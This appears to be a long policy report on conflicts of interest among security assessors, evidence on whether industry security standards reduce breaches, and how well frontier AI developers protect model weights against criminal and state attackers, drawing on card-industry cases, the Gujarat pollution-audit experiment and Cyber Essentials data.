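Suppose an assessor makes $60,000 a year in profit from assessing Fernhill and $90,000 from selling it other services, and expects to keep the client for five more years. *V* is then $750,000. If a fail makes Fernhill 40 percentage points more likely to leave, an honest fail costs the assessor $300,000 on average. If a false pass has a 2% chance of being exposed, and exposure would cost the assessor $5 million, a false pass costs $100,000 on average. The false pass is more profitable as long as the chance of exposure is below 6%.

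These numbers are invented, but the chance of a bad assessment being exposed is probably small for payment cards. Thieves have to break in, someone has to notice, and investigators have to ask what the company's security was like on the day of the assessment. Even then, the assessor can usually say that the controls lapsed later.

Some clients want a strict assessor. An AI developer could lose its most valuable asset, so it has more reason than a shop to learn about its weaknesses, and it might not switch assessors after a fail. But much of the harm from a stolen model would fall on other people, and a developer might want a frank private report while still wanting a certificate that reassures the public.

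### Two lawsuits against assessors

Exposure would cost assessors more if the victims of a breach could sue them. After the CardSystems breach, a bank tried.

Merrick Bank was the acquiring bank for about 125,000 merchants. It would not let CardSystems process their payments until the company was certified under Visa's security programme. In June 2004 the assessor Savvis reported that CardSystems should be certified, and Merrick let it process the payments. After the breach, Merrick said it had paid $16 million to Visa and Mastercard, according to the trade publication SC Media. It sued Savvis for negligence in 2008.

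*Merrick Bank Corporation v. Savvis, Inc. et al* (2010), a U.S. District Court for the District of Arizona ruling on whether the suit could continue, sets out Merrick's allegations. According to Merrick, a forensic report found that CardSystems had been storing unencrypted card data for more than five years when Savvis certified it. If so, the certificate was wrong from the start, and the theft cannot be blamed on a later lapse. Merrick also said that Cable & Wireless, which began the assessment in 2003, had spent three days at CardSystems' site, but later said the true figure was one day. Savvis continued the work in 2004 without visiting.

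The legal dispute was about who was entitled to rely on the report. Under Arizona law, a professional who carelessly supplies wrong information is liable only to a limited group they meant to inform. Savvis pointed out that every page of its report was marked "Confidential" and "Not for redistribution". Judge Cindy Jorgenson let the suit go on because Merrick described itself as one of a small group of banks whose decisions depended on the certificate. The court had already dismissed negligence claims by Cumis, which insured credit unions, because the credit unions were no closer to Savvis than anyone else in the card system.

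The law firm Hunton thought the case could make security auditors liable for their clients' breaches. But no court appears to have decided whether Savvis was careless, and by early 2011 the company expected none of its legal proceedings to have a material effect on its finances. The treatment of the credit unions is a bad sign for AI, because a hospital attacked with a stolen model would be even further removed from the developer's assessor than the credit unions were from Savvis.

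Trustmark National Bank and Green Bank filed the other suit on 24 March 2014, against Target and the assessor Trustwave over the 2013 breach, but soon dropped it. They sought at least $5 million for the cost of cancelling and reissuing cards. Fox Business' *Banks Drop Data-Breach Suit Against Target, Trustwave* reported that Trustwave had told Target it was compliant two months before the breach. American Banker's *Green Bank Withdraws Suit Against Trustwave, Target* reported that Trustwave's chief executive wrote to customers on 29 March that the firm had nothing to do with the breach and did not provide data security services to Target.

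Trustmark had withdrawn its suit by the end of the month, and Green Bank followed on 31 March. Neither bank gave a reason. Digital Transactions reported that both kept the right to sue again, and called suing an assessor a rare step. The withdrawals left unresolved what work, if any, Trustwave had done for Target.

### Oversight by the FTC and the Council

In March 2016 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, ordered nine assessment firms to explain how they worked. The firms included Verizon, PricewaterhouseCoopers, Mandiant and SecurityMetrics (FTC, 2016).

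Many of the FTC's questions concerned this incentive. It asked how assessors and their clients interact and what other services the firms sold, and it requested sample assessments. The orders covered bidding, staffing, and the number and percentage of clients that each firm passed or failed, according to the legal blog Data Protection Report (2016). The firms also had to report how much of their revenue came from assessments, according to JD Supra, a website that carries law firms' articles.

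Those answers could have shown whether the firms that depended most on assessment fees also passed the most clients. The FTC does not appear to have published any findings, so the best data collected on card assessors' pass rates are not public.

The Council handles day-to-day discipline. Since 2008 it has reviewed each assessor firm every year or two, partly by reading reports with the clients' details blacked out. SC Media's *PCI Council revokes company's QSA status* quotes the Council's Bob Russo as saying the reviewers look at the evidence behind each report to make sure assessors aren't "rubber-stamping". A reviewer who sees only the paperwork can catch an assessor who collected no evidence, but would have more trouble catching one who looked in the wrong places and documented the work well.

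The harshest penalty is removal from the list of approved assessors. The Council removed a company called Chief Security Officers, effective 3 August 2011, according to Dark Reading's *PCI QSA Status Revocation A Shot Across The Bow For QSAs?*. It did not say what the firm had done. An executive at another assessor said he had not heard of an earlier case, although some firms had left the programme voluntarily and the Council had put others on probation, which it calls remediation.

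Trustwave's payment-software assessment practice later went into remediation too, according to Digital Transactions' *PCI Council Puts Trustwave's Payment-Software Assessment Practice 'In Remediation'*. Trustwave was one of the largest assessors, possibly the largest. It had to tell its customers but could keep assessing software, and its larger business of assessing merchants was unaffected. The company called the period "business as usual". Nobody explained the reasons for the remediation, so outsiders cannot tell whether the Council treated the two firms consistently.

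The PCI Security Standards Council's *QSA Remediation Statement* lists eight principles for assessors, and the first is to uphold the client's best interest. The others include consistent procedures and factual, defensible opinions. Its examples of failings that can lead to remediation are missing documentation, a weak internal quality programme and lapsed insurance; they do not include a wrong verdict.

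The PCI Security Standards Council has tightened its independence rules for assessors over time. The change log in its *Qualification Requirements for Qualified Security Assessors (QSA)* (2021) records stricter rules on separation of duties in 2015 and a requirement in 2021, fifteen years after the Council's founding, that assessor firms have a conflict-of-interest policy. A firm may still assess controls it designed for a client, as long as a different employee does the assessing and the firm documents the separation. This stops people from assessing their own work, but the firm still profits from both contracts.

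### The allegations against Delve

In 2026 a dispute began over SOC 2 reports, which accountants issue and some AI developers use. Delve, a start-up, sells software that helps companies get these reports and similar certificates quickly. An anonymous whistleblower alleged that Delve's process had removed the independent validation that makes a SOC 2 report worth having.

According to IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), the whistleblower said that audit conclusions existed before the observation period had ended. Reports allegedly marked controls as effective despite missing evidence on access reviews, logging or incident response tests. If this is true, hundreds of companies could be relying on such reports. In *Delve*, the whistleblower, writing as DeepDelver, also alleged that the start-up hosted public "trust pages" listing security measures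 its clients had never put in place.

Delve rejected the allegations. It said that its software doesn't produce the compliance reports and that the final opinions come from independent auditors. It described the supposedly pre-filled evidence as standard templates. *The Delve Scandal*, published by Captain Compliance, which sells compliance services itself, reported that Delve had raised $32 million and later left the start-up programme Y Combinator, though its departure doesn't establish that the allegations are true.

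Even by Delve's account, a software company now prepares much of the material that a client's auditor reads. If that company also steers clients to particular auditors, those auditors depend on it for business. A client who buys a certificate because it is quick to get has little reason to object. An AI standards body would therefore need rules for the firms that prepare a developer's evidence as well as for the assessors.

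### What changed pollution auditors' behaviour in Gujarat

The best evidence on auditors chosen and paid by the companies they audit comes from India. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with Gujarat's environmental regulator. Since 1996, a court order had required heavily polluting plants to hire private auditors, who visited three times a year, measured pollution and reported to the regulator.

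The system's rules looked strict. Auditors needed technical qualifications and recertification every two years, and they could lose their certification for false reports. A firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. At that price, some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

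The researchers took all 473 plants in two regions that were subject to the audits, and randomly put about half under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report concluded.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks.
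- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Repeat readings at plants under the old rules showed that auditors often understated pollution. For suspended particles, an air pollutant, auditors reported 7% of plants over the legal limit and 73% in a narrow band just below it, while the engineers found 59% over the limit. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

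Under the new rules, that share fell by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more honestly where the new rules applied, so better auditors did not cause the improvement. Some false reporting continued, and readings still clustered just under the limit more than they should have.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules than at those under the old rules. Most of the fall was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, which risked the regulator's harshest penalties. The share of readings within the legal limit barely rose. A few extremely dirty plants under the old rules account for part of the gap. It shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap the highest readings, though they had reasons to think those readings were genuine.

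The experiment tested the new rules as a package, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Two results hint that tying pay to accuracy and repeating auditors' work may each have helped. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when pay began to depend on accuracy. Under the old rules, auditors became more accurate when engineers had recently repeated their work.

### Would the same reforms work for security?

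Paying security assessors for accuracy would punish some honest ones. A second engineer can repeat a pollution reading a week later with the same equipment, but a security assessment includes many judgements on which honest assessors can disagree, such as whether a compensating control reduces the risk enough. Even when a repeat check shows that an assessor missed something, it may not show whether the cause was bias, haste or bad luck.

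There is some evidence that client pressure distorts judgements as well as measurements. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same company differed more when the company-paid agency probably had more business at stake. Duflo and colleagues also cite psychologists who argue that auditors deeply involved with a client can't stay impartial even if they try. If the psychologists are right, assessors may give false passes without ever calculating whether the inequality holds.

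The markets also differ in size. Gujarat had 473 plants and about 40 audit firms, so random assignment could separate almost any plant from almost any auditor. There are only a few frontier developers, and everyone would know which assessor had been assigned to each.

Plants in Gujarat also had reason to fear an honest report, because the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about 10% of the plants in the sample in the year before the experiment. FASSO would impose no fines, so a truthful failing report might have few consequences for a developer. Customers would still learn more about a developer's security from more honest assessments, but the experiment doesn't show that truthful reports change behaviour without the threat of penalties.

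### Remedies for AI assessments

The inequality gives a rough test of the proposed remedies. The table applies each one separately to Fernhill's assessor.

| Change to the rules | Average cost of an honest fail | Average cost of a false pass | Does a false pass still pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $300,000 | $100,000 | Yes |
| Damages double the cost of exposure | $300,000 | $200,000 | Yes |
| The assessor may sell the client nothing else | $120,000 | $100,000 | Barely |
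| The client must change assessor after two more years | $120,000 | $100,000 | Barely |
| A second team re-checks one assessment in five and catches half of the false passes | $300,000 | $590,000 | No |
| A standards body assigns the assessor | $0 | $100,000 | No |

Changing the invented numbers would change the borderline results. The ranking is more informative. Taking away the client's choice of assessor or making exposure much more likely has a larger effect than slightly increasing the penalty for exposure.

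**Assignment and pooled fees.** Developers would pay into a common fund, and the standards body would choose each assessor at random and pay it a fixed fee. If developers could still choose their assessors, a common fund would not stop them from picking lenient ones, and if they negotiated the fee, an assigned assessor might offer a lenient report for a side payment. The zero in the table also assumes that the standards body doesn't favour lenient assessors. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic controlled the fund, an assessor that failed one of them might worry about losing its place on the list, so people who don't work for any developer would have to run the assignments.

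**Re-checks.** Duflo and colleagues cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires in which higher pay reduced corruption only when there was a reasonably high chance of an audit. For weights, a second team could repeat the parts of an assessment that have clear answers, such as which accounts can read the weights, or whether copying out a test file triggers the alarm. The economist David Rahman (2012), whom Duflo and colleagues also cite, makes a theoretical case for secretly changing something and seeing whether the inspector reports it. Hiding a dummy checkpoint and seeing whether the assessor reports it would apply this idea to weights. Re-checks of weight security carry a risk that pollution audits don't, because each extra team that studies a developer's defences is another group that spies could recruit from.

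Contracts could avoid the problem that defeated Cumis by naming the parties entitled to rely on a certificate, such as the standards body, insurers and large customers. But an assessor can lose no more than its assets and insurance cover, and the theft of a frontier model could cause losses far greater than either. Heavy liability might also drive away the few firms able to do the work.

**Rotation.** Gujarat's three-year limit on an auditor's time with a client did not prevent widespread false reports, presumably because each new auditor faced the same pressure as the last. Rotation slightly raises the chance of exposure, since a new assessor might find its predecessor's mistakes, but the new assessor would also have to learn an unfamiliar training cluster. Three former chairmen of the US Securities and Exchange Commission supported compulsory rotation for company auditors during the debates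 over the 2002 Sarbanes-Oxley Act, but Congress left it out.

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit now led by Miles Brundage that promotes outside audits of frontier developers, has proposed four AI Assurance Levels. They range from an audit of a system over a limited period to continuous checking meant to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. Readers of a certificate could see from its level how thoroughly the assessor had checked. Merrick could not tell from Savvis's report that the assessors had spent at most three days on site. But a level alone doesn't change who picks the assessor, and a developer could shop for a firm that awards high levels easily.

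Brundage distinguishes shallow outside tests, which use only a product's ordinary interface, from full audits, which examine training data and internal documents. A test through the public API can't show who is able to copy the weights, so a security assessor needs deeper access, which developers will want to limit.

Brundage also wants protection for whistleblowers, partly because outside assessments are imperfect. If employees can report problems safely, their silence becomes some evidence that nothing is badly wrong. He suggests extending the bounties that have worked in the financial sector. Whistleblowers make exposure more likely without another inspection team. The claims about Delve reached the public through an anonymous writer and leaked files. The same protection would have to cover assessors' staff, who are the first to see when an assessor takes shortcuts.

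### How many firms could do the work?

The payment card industry has plenty of assessors. The PCI Security Standards Council chose its assessor advisory group for 2026 to 2028 from 421 organisations, according to Integrity360, one of the firms selected. There is no comparable count of firms that could assess a frontier developer's defences against state-backed thieves.

Probably few of those 421 firms are both qualified to assess a frontier developer and independent of it. If one in ten understands large training clusters and the methods of state attackers, one in five of these has enough staff with security clearance, and half of those do no other business with a frontier developer, about four firms would be left. These fractions are guesses, but an assessor would need to meet all three requirements, and firms that meet one may be especially likely to fail another. Mandiant, which the FTC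 questioned in 2016, knows a great deal about state-backed hackers, but Google has owned it since 2022. Google therefore could not treat it as an independent assessor, and OpenAI or Anthropic would be very unlikely to let it study their defences.

An industry body can train assessors, but it can't give them security clearances. In the United States, a company needs a government agency or an already cleared contractor to sponsor it for one. A developer based outside the country might not want inspectors with ties to the US government.

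Much of the assessment work needs no security clearance. An assessor can trace copies of the weights, check access lists and test a cap on outgoing traffic using public knowledge. Clearance matters for judging whether those defences would stop a particular state's current methods, and for running tests that imitate those methods. A standards body could divide the job, assigning commercial firms at random to most of it and a small cleared team to the rest. Keeping the cleared team independent would be harder, because with three or four candidates a random draw would soon send the same people back to the same developer.

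Assessors' job prospects create a further conflict of interest. Developers and assessment firms recruit from the same small group of security specialists, and developers can usually pay more. An assessor who hopes to work for a developer has a reason to be lenient with it, even if fees are pooled or assignments are random. A standards body could bar assessors from joining a company they had recently assessed, but this would make the job less attractive when few people are qualified to do it.

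## Do industry security standards reduce theft at all?

The card industry had no figures to show Congress in 2009 that its security standard, PCI DSS, had reduced breaches, but better evidence has appeared since. Most of it comes from Verizon's breach investigations, a British government scheme called Cyber Essentials, and the American switch to chip cards. All of it suggests some benefit, but how much the standards caused is harder to determine, because companies that adopt a standard often differed from the others beforehand.

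### Breached companies met fewer requirements

Verizon assesses companies against PCI DSS and also investigates card thefts. In 2010 it compared about 200 assessments from 2008 and 2009 with its breach cases and reported that breached companies were 50% less likely to be compliant than its assessment clients.

Verizon (2016) repeated the comparison for each of the standard's twelve requirements, using 2015 data on companies that had lost card data and companies that had an interim assessment. The breached companies were behind by an average of 42 percentage points. The widest gap, 86 points, was in recording and monitoring access.

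The difference in compliance is unlikely to be due to chance. Verizon found that none of the breached companies were fully compliant, whereas 37.1% of the comparison companies were. The published percentages fit a group of only 16 breached companies. If those companies had been as likely to be fully compliant as the others, the chance that none of the 16 would be was 0.629¹⁶, or less than one in a thousand.

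But the 42-point figure appears to mix two measures. For the comparison companies, Verizon used the average share of a requirement's controls that were in place. For the breached companies, it used the share of companies that had the requirement in place. A company that lacks one control in ten scores 90% on the first measure but may count as a failure on the second. The table shows three requirements for which Verizon published all the figures.

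| Requirement | Breached companies that met it | Average share of its controls in place at comparison companies | Gap Verizon reported | Comparison companies that met it in full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firewalls | 31% | 93% | 62 points | 70% |
| Secure settings | 88% | 91% | 3 points | 80% |
| Protection of stored data | 31% | 90% | 59 points | 74% |

Using the last column instead of the average shrinks the gap for firewalls from 62 points to 39 and puts breached companies ahead on secure settings. Even these gaps are uncertain. Verizon counted investigators' "partial yes" answers as compliance, which makes breached companies look more compliant. But investigators who know how the thieves got in also know where to look for failures, which may make those companies look less compliant.

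The choice of companies matters more than the arithmetic. Most of the breached companies had never formally declared that they complied with PCI DSS, while the comparison companies had all hired Verizon to assess them. Verizon adds that none of its assessment clients had reported a theft of card data after an assessment, though it doesn't say how many clients it had. The assessed companies clearly had better security, but this may be because of PCI DSS or because they would have taken security seriously anyway.

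### How a useless certificate can look effective

A selection effect is a difference between certified and uncertified firms that existed before certification. Suppose there are 10,000 firms, half careful and half careless. A careful firm has a 2% chance of a breach each year, and a careless one has a 10% chance. Certification doesn't change either chance, but careful firms find it easier to obtain, so 4,000 of them get certified, along with 1,000 careless firms.

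| | Careful firms | Careless firms | Breaches in a year | Breach rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified | 4,000 | 1,000 | 80 + 100 = 180 | 3.6% |
| Uncertified | 1,000 | 4,000 | 20 + 400 = 420 | 8.4% |

Certified firms have 57% fewer breaches, but certification did not cause the difference. Most certified firms are careful, so it still makes sense for customers to prefer certified suppliers. Requiring every firm to get the certificate, as a government might, would not prevent any breaches.

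Other biases make standards look worse than they are. The UK government's *Cyber security longitudinal survey* (2026) interviews the same medium and large businesses and high-income charities over several years. Organisations harmed by an incident were more likely to improve their adherence to the Cyber Essentials controls afterwards. If breaches push firms towards a standard, many of the firms that follow it will be recent victims. Firms with better monitoring also notice more attacks, and the UK government cautions in an earlier edition that organisations can only report incidents they have detected.

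### What Cyber Essentials has achieved

Cyber Essentials provides some of the best evidence on whether basic security rules work, although it is a government scheme and so can't show whether an industry would write good ones. Before launching it in 2014, British government specialists studied attacks on several large organisations. The attackers were capable but used ordinary techniques, and at least one of five controls would have stopped each attack from progressing, according to *A decade of Cyber Essentials* by Anne W, an official at the National Cyber Security Centre. The controls are firewalls, secure settings, limits on user accounts, protection against malicious software, and prompt security updates.

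For the basic Cyber Essentials certificate, an organisation assesses itself, a board member signs the answers, and a private certification body reviews them. Cyber Essentials Plus adds independent testing.

The most widely quoted evidence comes from insurance claims. Smaller organisations that certify can get free cyber cover, and the insurer compares their claims with those of organisations without a certificate. The NCSC's *Annual Review 2022* (2022) reported that certified small and medium-sized organisations were 60% less likely to make a claim. The next year's review put the reduction at 80%, and by 2024 the figure was 92%. Feryal Clark, the cyber security minister, said in a speech that year that the government had always believed in the certification scheme but "can now prove" that it works, according to the UK government's text.

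The insurance figures don't prove that the standards reduce theft. The published statements give percentages without the number of claims, so a few claims could have changed them a lot. The five controls barely changed from 2022 to 2024, so the rise from 60% to 92% probably reflects changes in the policyholders, the claims or the counting. The policy covers only £25,000, and an organisation that received it free with a certificate might forget to use it, or might claim on a larger policy instead.

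Still, for selection alone to produce a 92% reduction, certified organisations would need less than a twelfth of the underlying risk of the others. The longitudinal survey gives a rough idea of how much risk varies. Of the organisations that reported harm from an incident at the first interview, 57% reported harm again at the second, compared with 16% of those that had reported no incident at first. If every organisation in the low-risk group were certified and none in the high-risk group were, certified organisations would suffer 72% less harm even if certification had no effect. That could explain the 60% figure, but not the 92%. But past incidents are a crude guide to risk, so the real differences between organisations may be larger.

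#### What the official evaluation measured

*Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), an independent study commissioned by the UK's science and technology department (DSIT), did not measure whether certification reduced attacks. The evaluators thought attacks were too infrequent, and organisations too reluctant to disclose them, for a survey to count them reliably. They surveyed 606 organisations with a current or lapsed certificate and 516 that had never had one.

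Of the certified organisations, 82% were confident that the controls protected them against common threats. But uncertified organisations were about as confident in their own security, which the evaluators attributed partly to overconfidence. Certified organisations also thought they would very likely have put the controls in place without the certificate, which is consistent with a selection effect. The evaluators did not match the two groups in detail, and only 6% of the uncertified organisations they phoned took part.

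Some of the evidence avoids the selection problem because it measures how many weaknesses the controls mitigate, so it doesn't matter which firms chose to certify. DSIT cites Such and colleagues (2015), who analysed 200 weaknesses that attackers could exploit from the internet and found that the five controls mitigated 99% of them. A later study of 20 small and medium-sized firms found 137 weaknesses, of which the controls fully mitigated 69% and partly mitigated another 29%. These results depend on firms applying the controls properly and don't cover routes such as bribery.

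Selection bias is also smaller when firms are required to certify, because they are less likely to be unusually careful than firms that volunteer. In DSIT's survey, 35% of users said they first certified mainly because government contracts required it. According to the NCSC, a wealth manager required more than 2,800 partner firms to get Cyber Essentials Plus and then saw about 80% fewer incidents. But the NCSC mentions no comparison group, so other security improvements or a change in attackers' targets could account for part of the fall.

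The insurance data, the technical studies and the wealth manager's experience all suggest a benefit, and they have different weaknesses, so basic standards probably do reduce common attacks. Nobody has measured the size of that reduction well. DSIT states that Cyber Essentials does not address more advanced, targeted attacks, so the evidence covers roughly the attackers that RAND places at OC1 and OC2.

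### Studies that could separate cause from selection

DSIT's evaluators considered tracking organisations from before they certified, or estimating what would have happened without the scheme. They chose a simple comparison group because it was quicker. Several other designs would give a clearer answer.

| Design | What it would find for the useless certificate | What could still mislead |
|---|---|---|
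| Compare certified and uncertified firms | 57% fewer breaches | Careful firms certify more often |
| Compare firms of the same size, sector and security spending | A smaller difference, or none if the match is good | Researchers can't observe everything that makes a firm careful |
| Follow firms before and after certification, alongside firms that never certify | No effect | Firms that certify after a breach might have improved anyway |
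| Compare firms just above and just below a size at which certification becomes compulsory | No effect | The result may not apply to much larger or smaller firms |
| Offer free certification to a random half of firms | No effect | A small study could miss a real benefit |

The random offer is the most convincing because a firm's character doesn't affect whether it gets the offer. The researchers would have to compare every firm that received the offer, including those that turned it down, with every firm that didn't. Comparing only the firms that accepted would reintroduce the selection effect.

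Such a study would have to be large. Suppose certification halves the yearly risk of a breach from 4% to 2%. If every firm in one group certified and none in the other did, researchers would need about 1,100 firms in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the offer raised certification only from 20% to 60%, the yearly breach rates would be 3.6% and 2.8%, and researchers would need about 7,600 firms in each group.

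Only about 31,000 of Britain's more than five million eligible organisations held a Cyber Essentials certificate in February 2024, according to The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics*. With so few certified, the country's record levels of cyberattacks are weak evidence of whether the scheme works.

The card networks could run a cheaper study with records they already have. If outside assessment reduces theft, merchants just above Visa's threshold for on-site assessments should have fewer breaches than those just below it, which can often assess themselves. Too few merchants are probably near the threshold in any single year to show a difference, but Visa could pool many years of data.

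No comparable study of frontier developers is possible, because there are only a few and a single theft would be a disaster. Any case for an AI standard has to rely on evidence from other industries and on tests of individual controls.

### Chip cards cut one kind of fraud and left another

The magnetic stripe on a payment card holds the same data for every purchase, so a thief who copies it can make a working duplicate. A chip produces a new code for each payment, so copied data is not enough to clone the chip. Most large European countries adopted chip cards in the early 2000s, but American banks and merchants held back. Verizon cites 2014 estimates that a chip card cost a bank about $3.50 to issue, compared with $1 for a stripe-only card, and that a new terminal cost a merchant $500 to $1,000.

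In October 2015 the card networks changed who paid for counterfeit card fraud in American shops. The issuing bank had usually borne the loss. Under the new industry rule, the loss fell on whichever side had not adopted the chip, so a shop that still swiped a chip card could have to pay for the fraud. Petrol stations got several more years to replace their pumps.

According to Mastercard figures reported by Verizon, the cost of counterfeit fraud fell by 54% between April 2015 and April 2016 at American retailers that had completed or nearly completed the switch to chip cards. The chip probably caused much of the fall because it directly blocks the method that counterfeiters used, though retailers that upgraded early may also have improved their security in other ways.

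A fall in fraud at upgraded shops can overstate the overall benefit, because criminals can take cloned cards to shops that still swipe or use stolen numbers online, where the chip plays no part. The Federal Reserve's *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016* (2018) put in-person card fraud at about $3.7 billion in 2015 and $2.9 billion in 2016. Remote fraud, mostly online and by phone, rose from about $3.4 billion to $4.6 billion over the same year, so total card fraud went up. Online shopping was also growing, so not all of the increase came from criminals changing their methods, but Verizon describes a similar move to remote fraud in other countries that adopted chips.

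The new rule shows that an industry can get many companies to buy better equipment by making them pay for the consequences of not having it. Rising fraud also helped, and Verizon considers it a key reason the switch finally made business sense for American banks. The episode is much weaker evidence that standards prevent data theft. Chips don't protect data inside a merchant's network. They make some stolen data less useful, but AI developers have no way to do the same to a copied weight file.

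### A nuclear institute and a chemical pledge

Two well-studied industries outside computing tried to regulate themselves after a disaster, with very different consequences for members that did badly.

American nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, because another accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about the institute *Hostages of Each Other*.

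The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) inspects each plant about every two years, using teams that include experienced staff from other companies' plants. The teams watch operators at work, interview staff and grade the plant. INPO keeps the grades from the public, but the companies' chief executives learn how their peers have done. A poor grade also raises premiums at the industry's mutual insurer. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a government agency, serves as a backstop and can close a plant.

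Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, shows why that backing matters. INPO criticised the plant repeatedly in the 1980s, but its owner didn't fix the problems. In 1987 the commission shut the plant down after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then gave the owner's board a scathing account of its management, and the company's top executives soon left. INPO's warnings had much more force after the regulator had acted.

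American reactors have become more reliable since INPO began work. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven a year per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one by the end of the 1990s. This doesn't prove that INPO caused the improvement, because every American operator belongs to it and there are no non-members to compare them with. The government also tightened its rules after 1979, and operators had their own reasons to avoid shutdowns, which are expensive.

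The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme does allow a comparison. The industry's American trade association adopted it in 1988, four years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members promised to follow codes on matters such as pollution, plant safety and transport. In its early years the programme did not require outside inspection, and the association did not expel members for breaking the codes.

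Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They compared members with non-members over about a decade, using the toxic releases that factories report to the US government and allowing for differences such as factory size and line of business. Members improved their environmental performance more slowly than non-members. Companies with worse records than others in their line of business were also more likely to join, whereas in the invented example the careful firms joined. A dirty company could gain a better reputation from membership without changing much.

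Later research found mixed effects. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger reported in 2013 that joining Responsible Care raised members' toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% relative to similar plants. In a separate paper the same year, they found that it reduced industrial accidents by about two-thirds. A plausible reason is that an accident damages the company's own plant and injures its own workers, whereas neighbours bear most of the harm from pollution. If so, a pledge can help when companies themselves benefit from the result, for instance by spreading good practice, but is much weaker when the harm falls on outsiders. Weight theft harms both the company and outsiders.

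INPO and Responsible Care differ in more than their penalties, since nuclear operators run similar machines under a strong regulator, while chemical companies make thousands of different products. But the contrast fits other cases, where rules with consequences have a better record than pledges. Pollution in Gujarat fell when honest audits exposed dirty plants to a regulator that could punish them. American shops bought chip-card terminals when the cost of fraud shifted to them. The electricity industry asked for legal powers after some companies ignored its voluntary rules.

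That record mostly concerns pollution, reliability and equipment purchases. As Mitch and colleagues acknowledged, there is too little public data to say which kind of regime works best for security.

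## Would AI companies write rules strict enough for the likely attackers?

On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that security reviews put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, the RAND level meant to stop criminal syndicates and insiders. Defences against states begin at SL4. The report relied on two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify it, according to The Jerusalem Post's *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches*. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) puts both companies below SL3. Either way, two of the three companies planning a standards body would fail a rule written to stop state-backed thieves.

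### Where the leading developers stand

Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* that Anthropic disputed the assessments, saying RAND had carried them out without access to its internal systems. The objection has some force, because an outsider may miss a secret control and rate the company too low, or miss a forgotten copy of the weights and rate it too high. So the reviews can't settle whether Anthropic is at SL3 or slightly below it.

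The objection matters much less for SL4, because Anthropic doesn't claim to stop states. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) excludes sophisticated insiders and state attackers with novel exploit chains from the scope of the company's protections. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is, the report adds that no frontier developer, including Anthropic, meets the bar of stopping such attackers.

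Others who know the field agree. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies, told the Financial Times that they were "not even fully" at SL3. A former member of Anthropic's security team argued in the talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* that developers weren't yet ready for attention from states. The newsletter article *Closing the AI Security Gap* also puts frontier developers at roughly SL3.

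#### Whom Anthropic's protections leave out

Anthropic calls its present tier of protection ASL-3, short for AI Safety Level 3. The name resembles RAND's SL3, but the two have different definitions. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists three groups that ASL-3 does not aim to stop:

- state programmes that specifically target the company, for instance through novel attacks or a compromised employee;
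- roughly ten other groups with state-level resources that can build attacks on undiscovered software flaws;
- sophisticated insiders.

A footnote defines the third group as insiders who have persistent access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access. The definition depends on permissions, not skill, so an ordinary engineer with the right access counts as sophisticated. RAND's SL3 is supposed to withstand an employee with access, so Anthropic's stated goal is narrower than SL3 on this point.

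Anthropic does have controls that would hinder an insider, and the February report describes ten notable ones. The table groups seven of them, and its last two columns are inferred from how each control works.

| Control | Whom it hinders most | A way that stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Staff sign in with physical security keys on approved devices | An outsider with a stolen password | An employee who signs in normally |
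| A second employee approves access to the weights | A lone insider, or a thief with one stolen account | Two people working together, or a flaw that bypasses the approval |
| Only approved software runs on staff devices | Criminals who use malware | An undiscovered flaw in approved software |
| The network caps outgoing data | Anyone copying the file remotely | Slow copying that nobody notices, or removal of hardware |
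| Cloud settings block copies outside approved storage | A careless researcher or a hurried thief | An attacker who controls the cloud provider's own systems |
| Staff with special privileges sign in again every hour | A thief with a stolen session | A thief who stays on the employee's machine |

These are sensible defences against criminals. None of the ten covers how buildings are constructed, where chips come from or how staff are vetted, although the report lists physical and supply-chain attacks among the threats the company considers. Readers can't judge the weak points either. According to ai.rud.is, the August report repeats the ten controls with caveats on six of them, but Anthropic redacted the caveats and didn't identify the six.

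The August report also gives reasons to expect that protecting weights will get harder. New computing capacity comes from providers whose security varies, and AI models improve faster than defences. As developers block other ways of copying a model, such as distillation through fake accounts, stealing the weights becomes more attractive by comparison. A standard that stayed at today's level would therefore protect weights less each year.

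#### Software that acts as an insider

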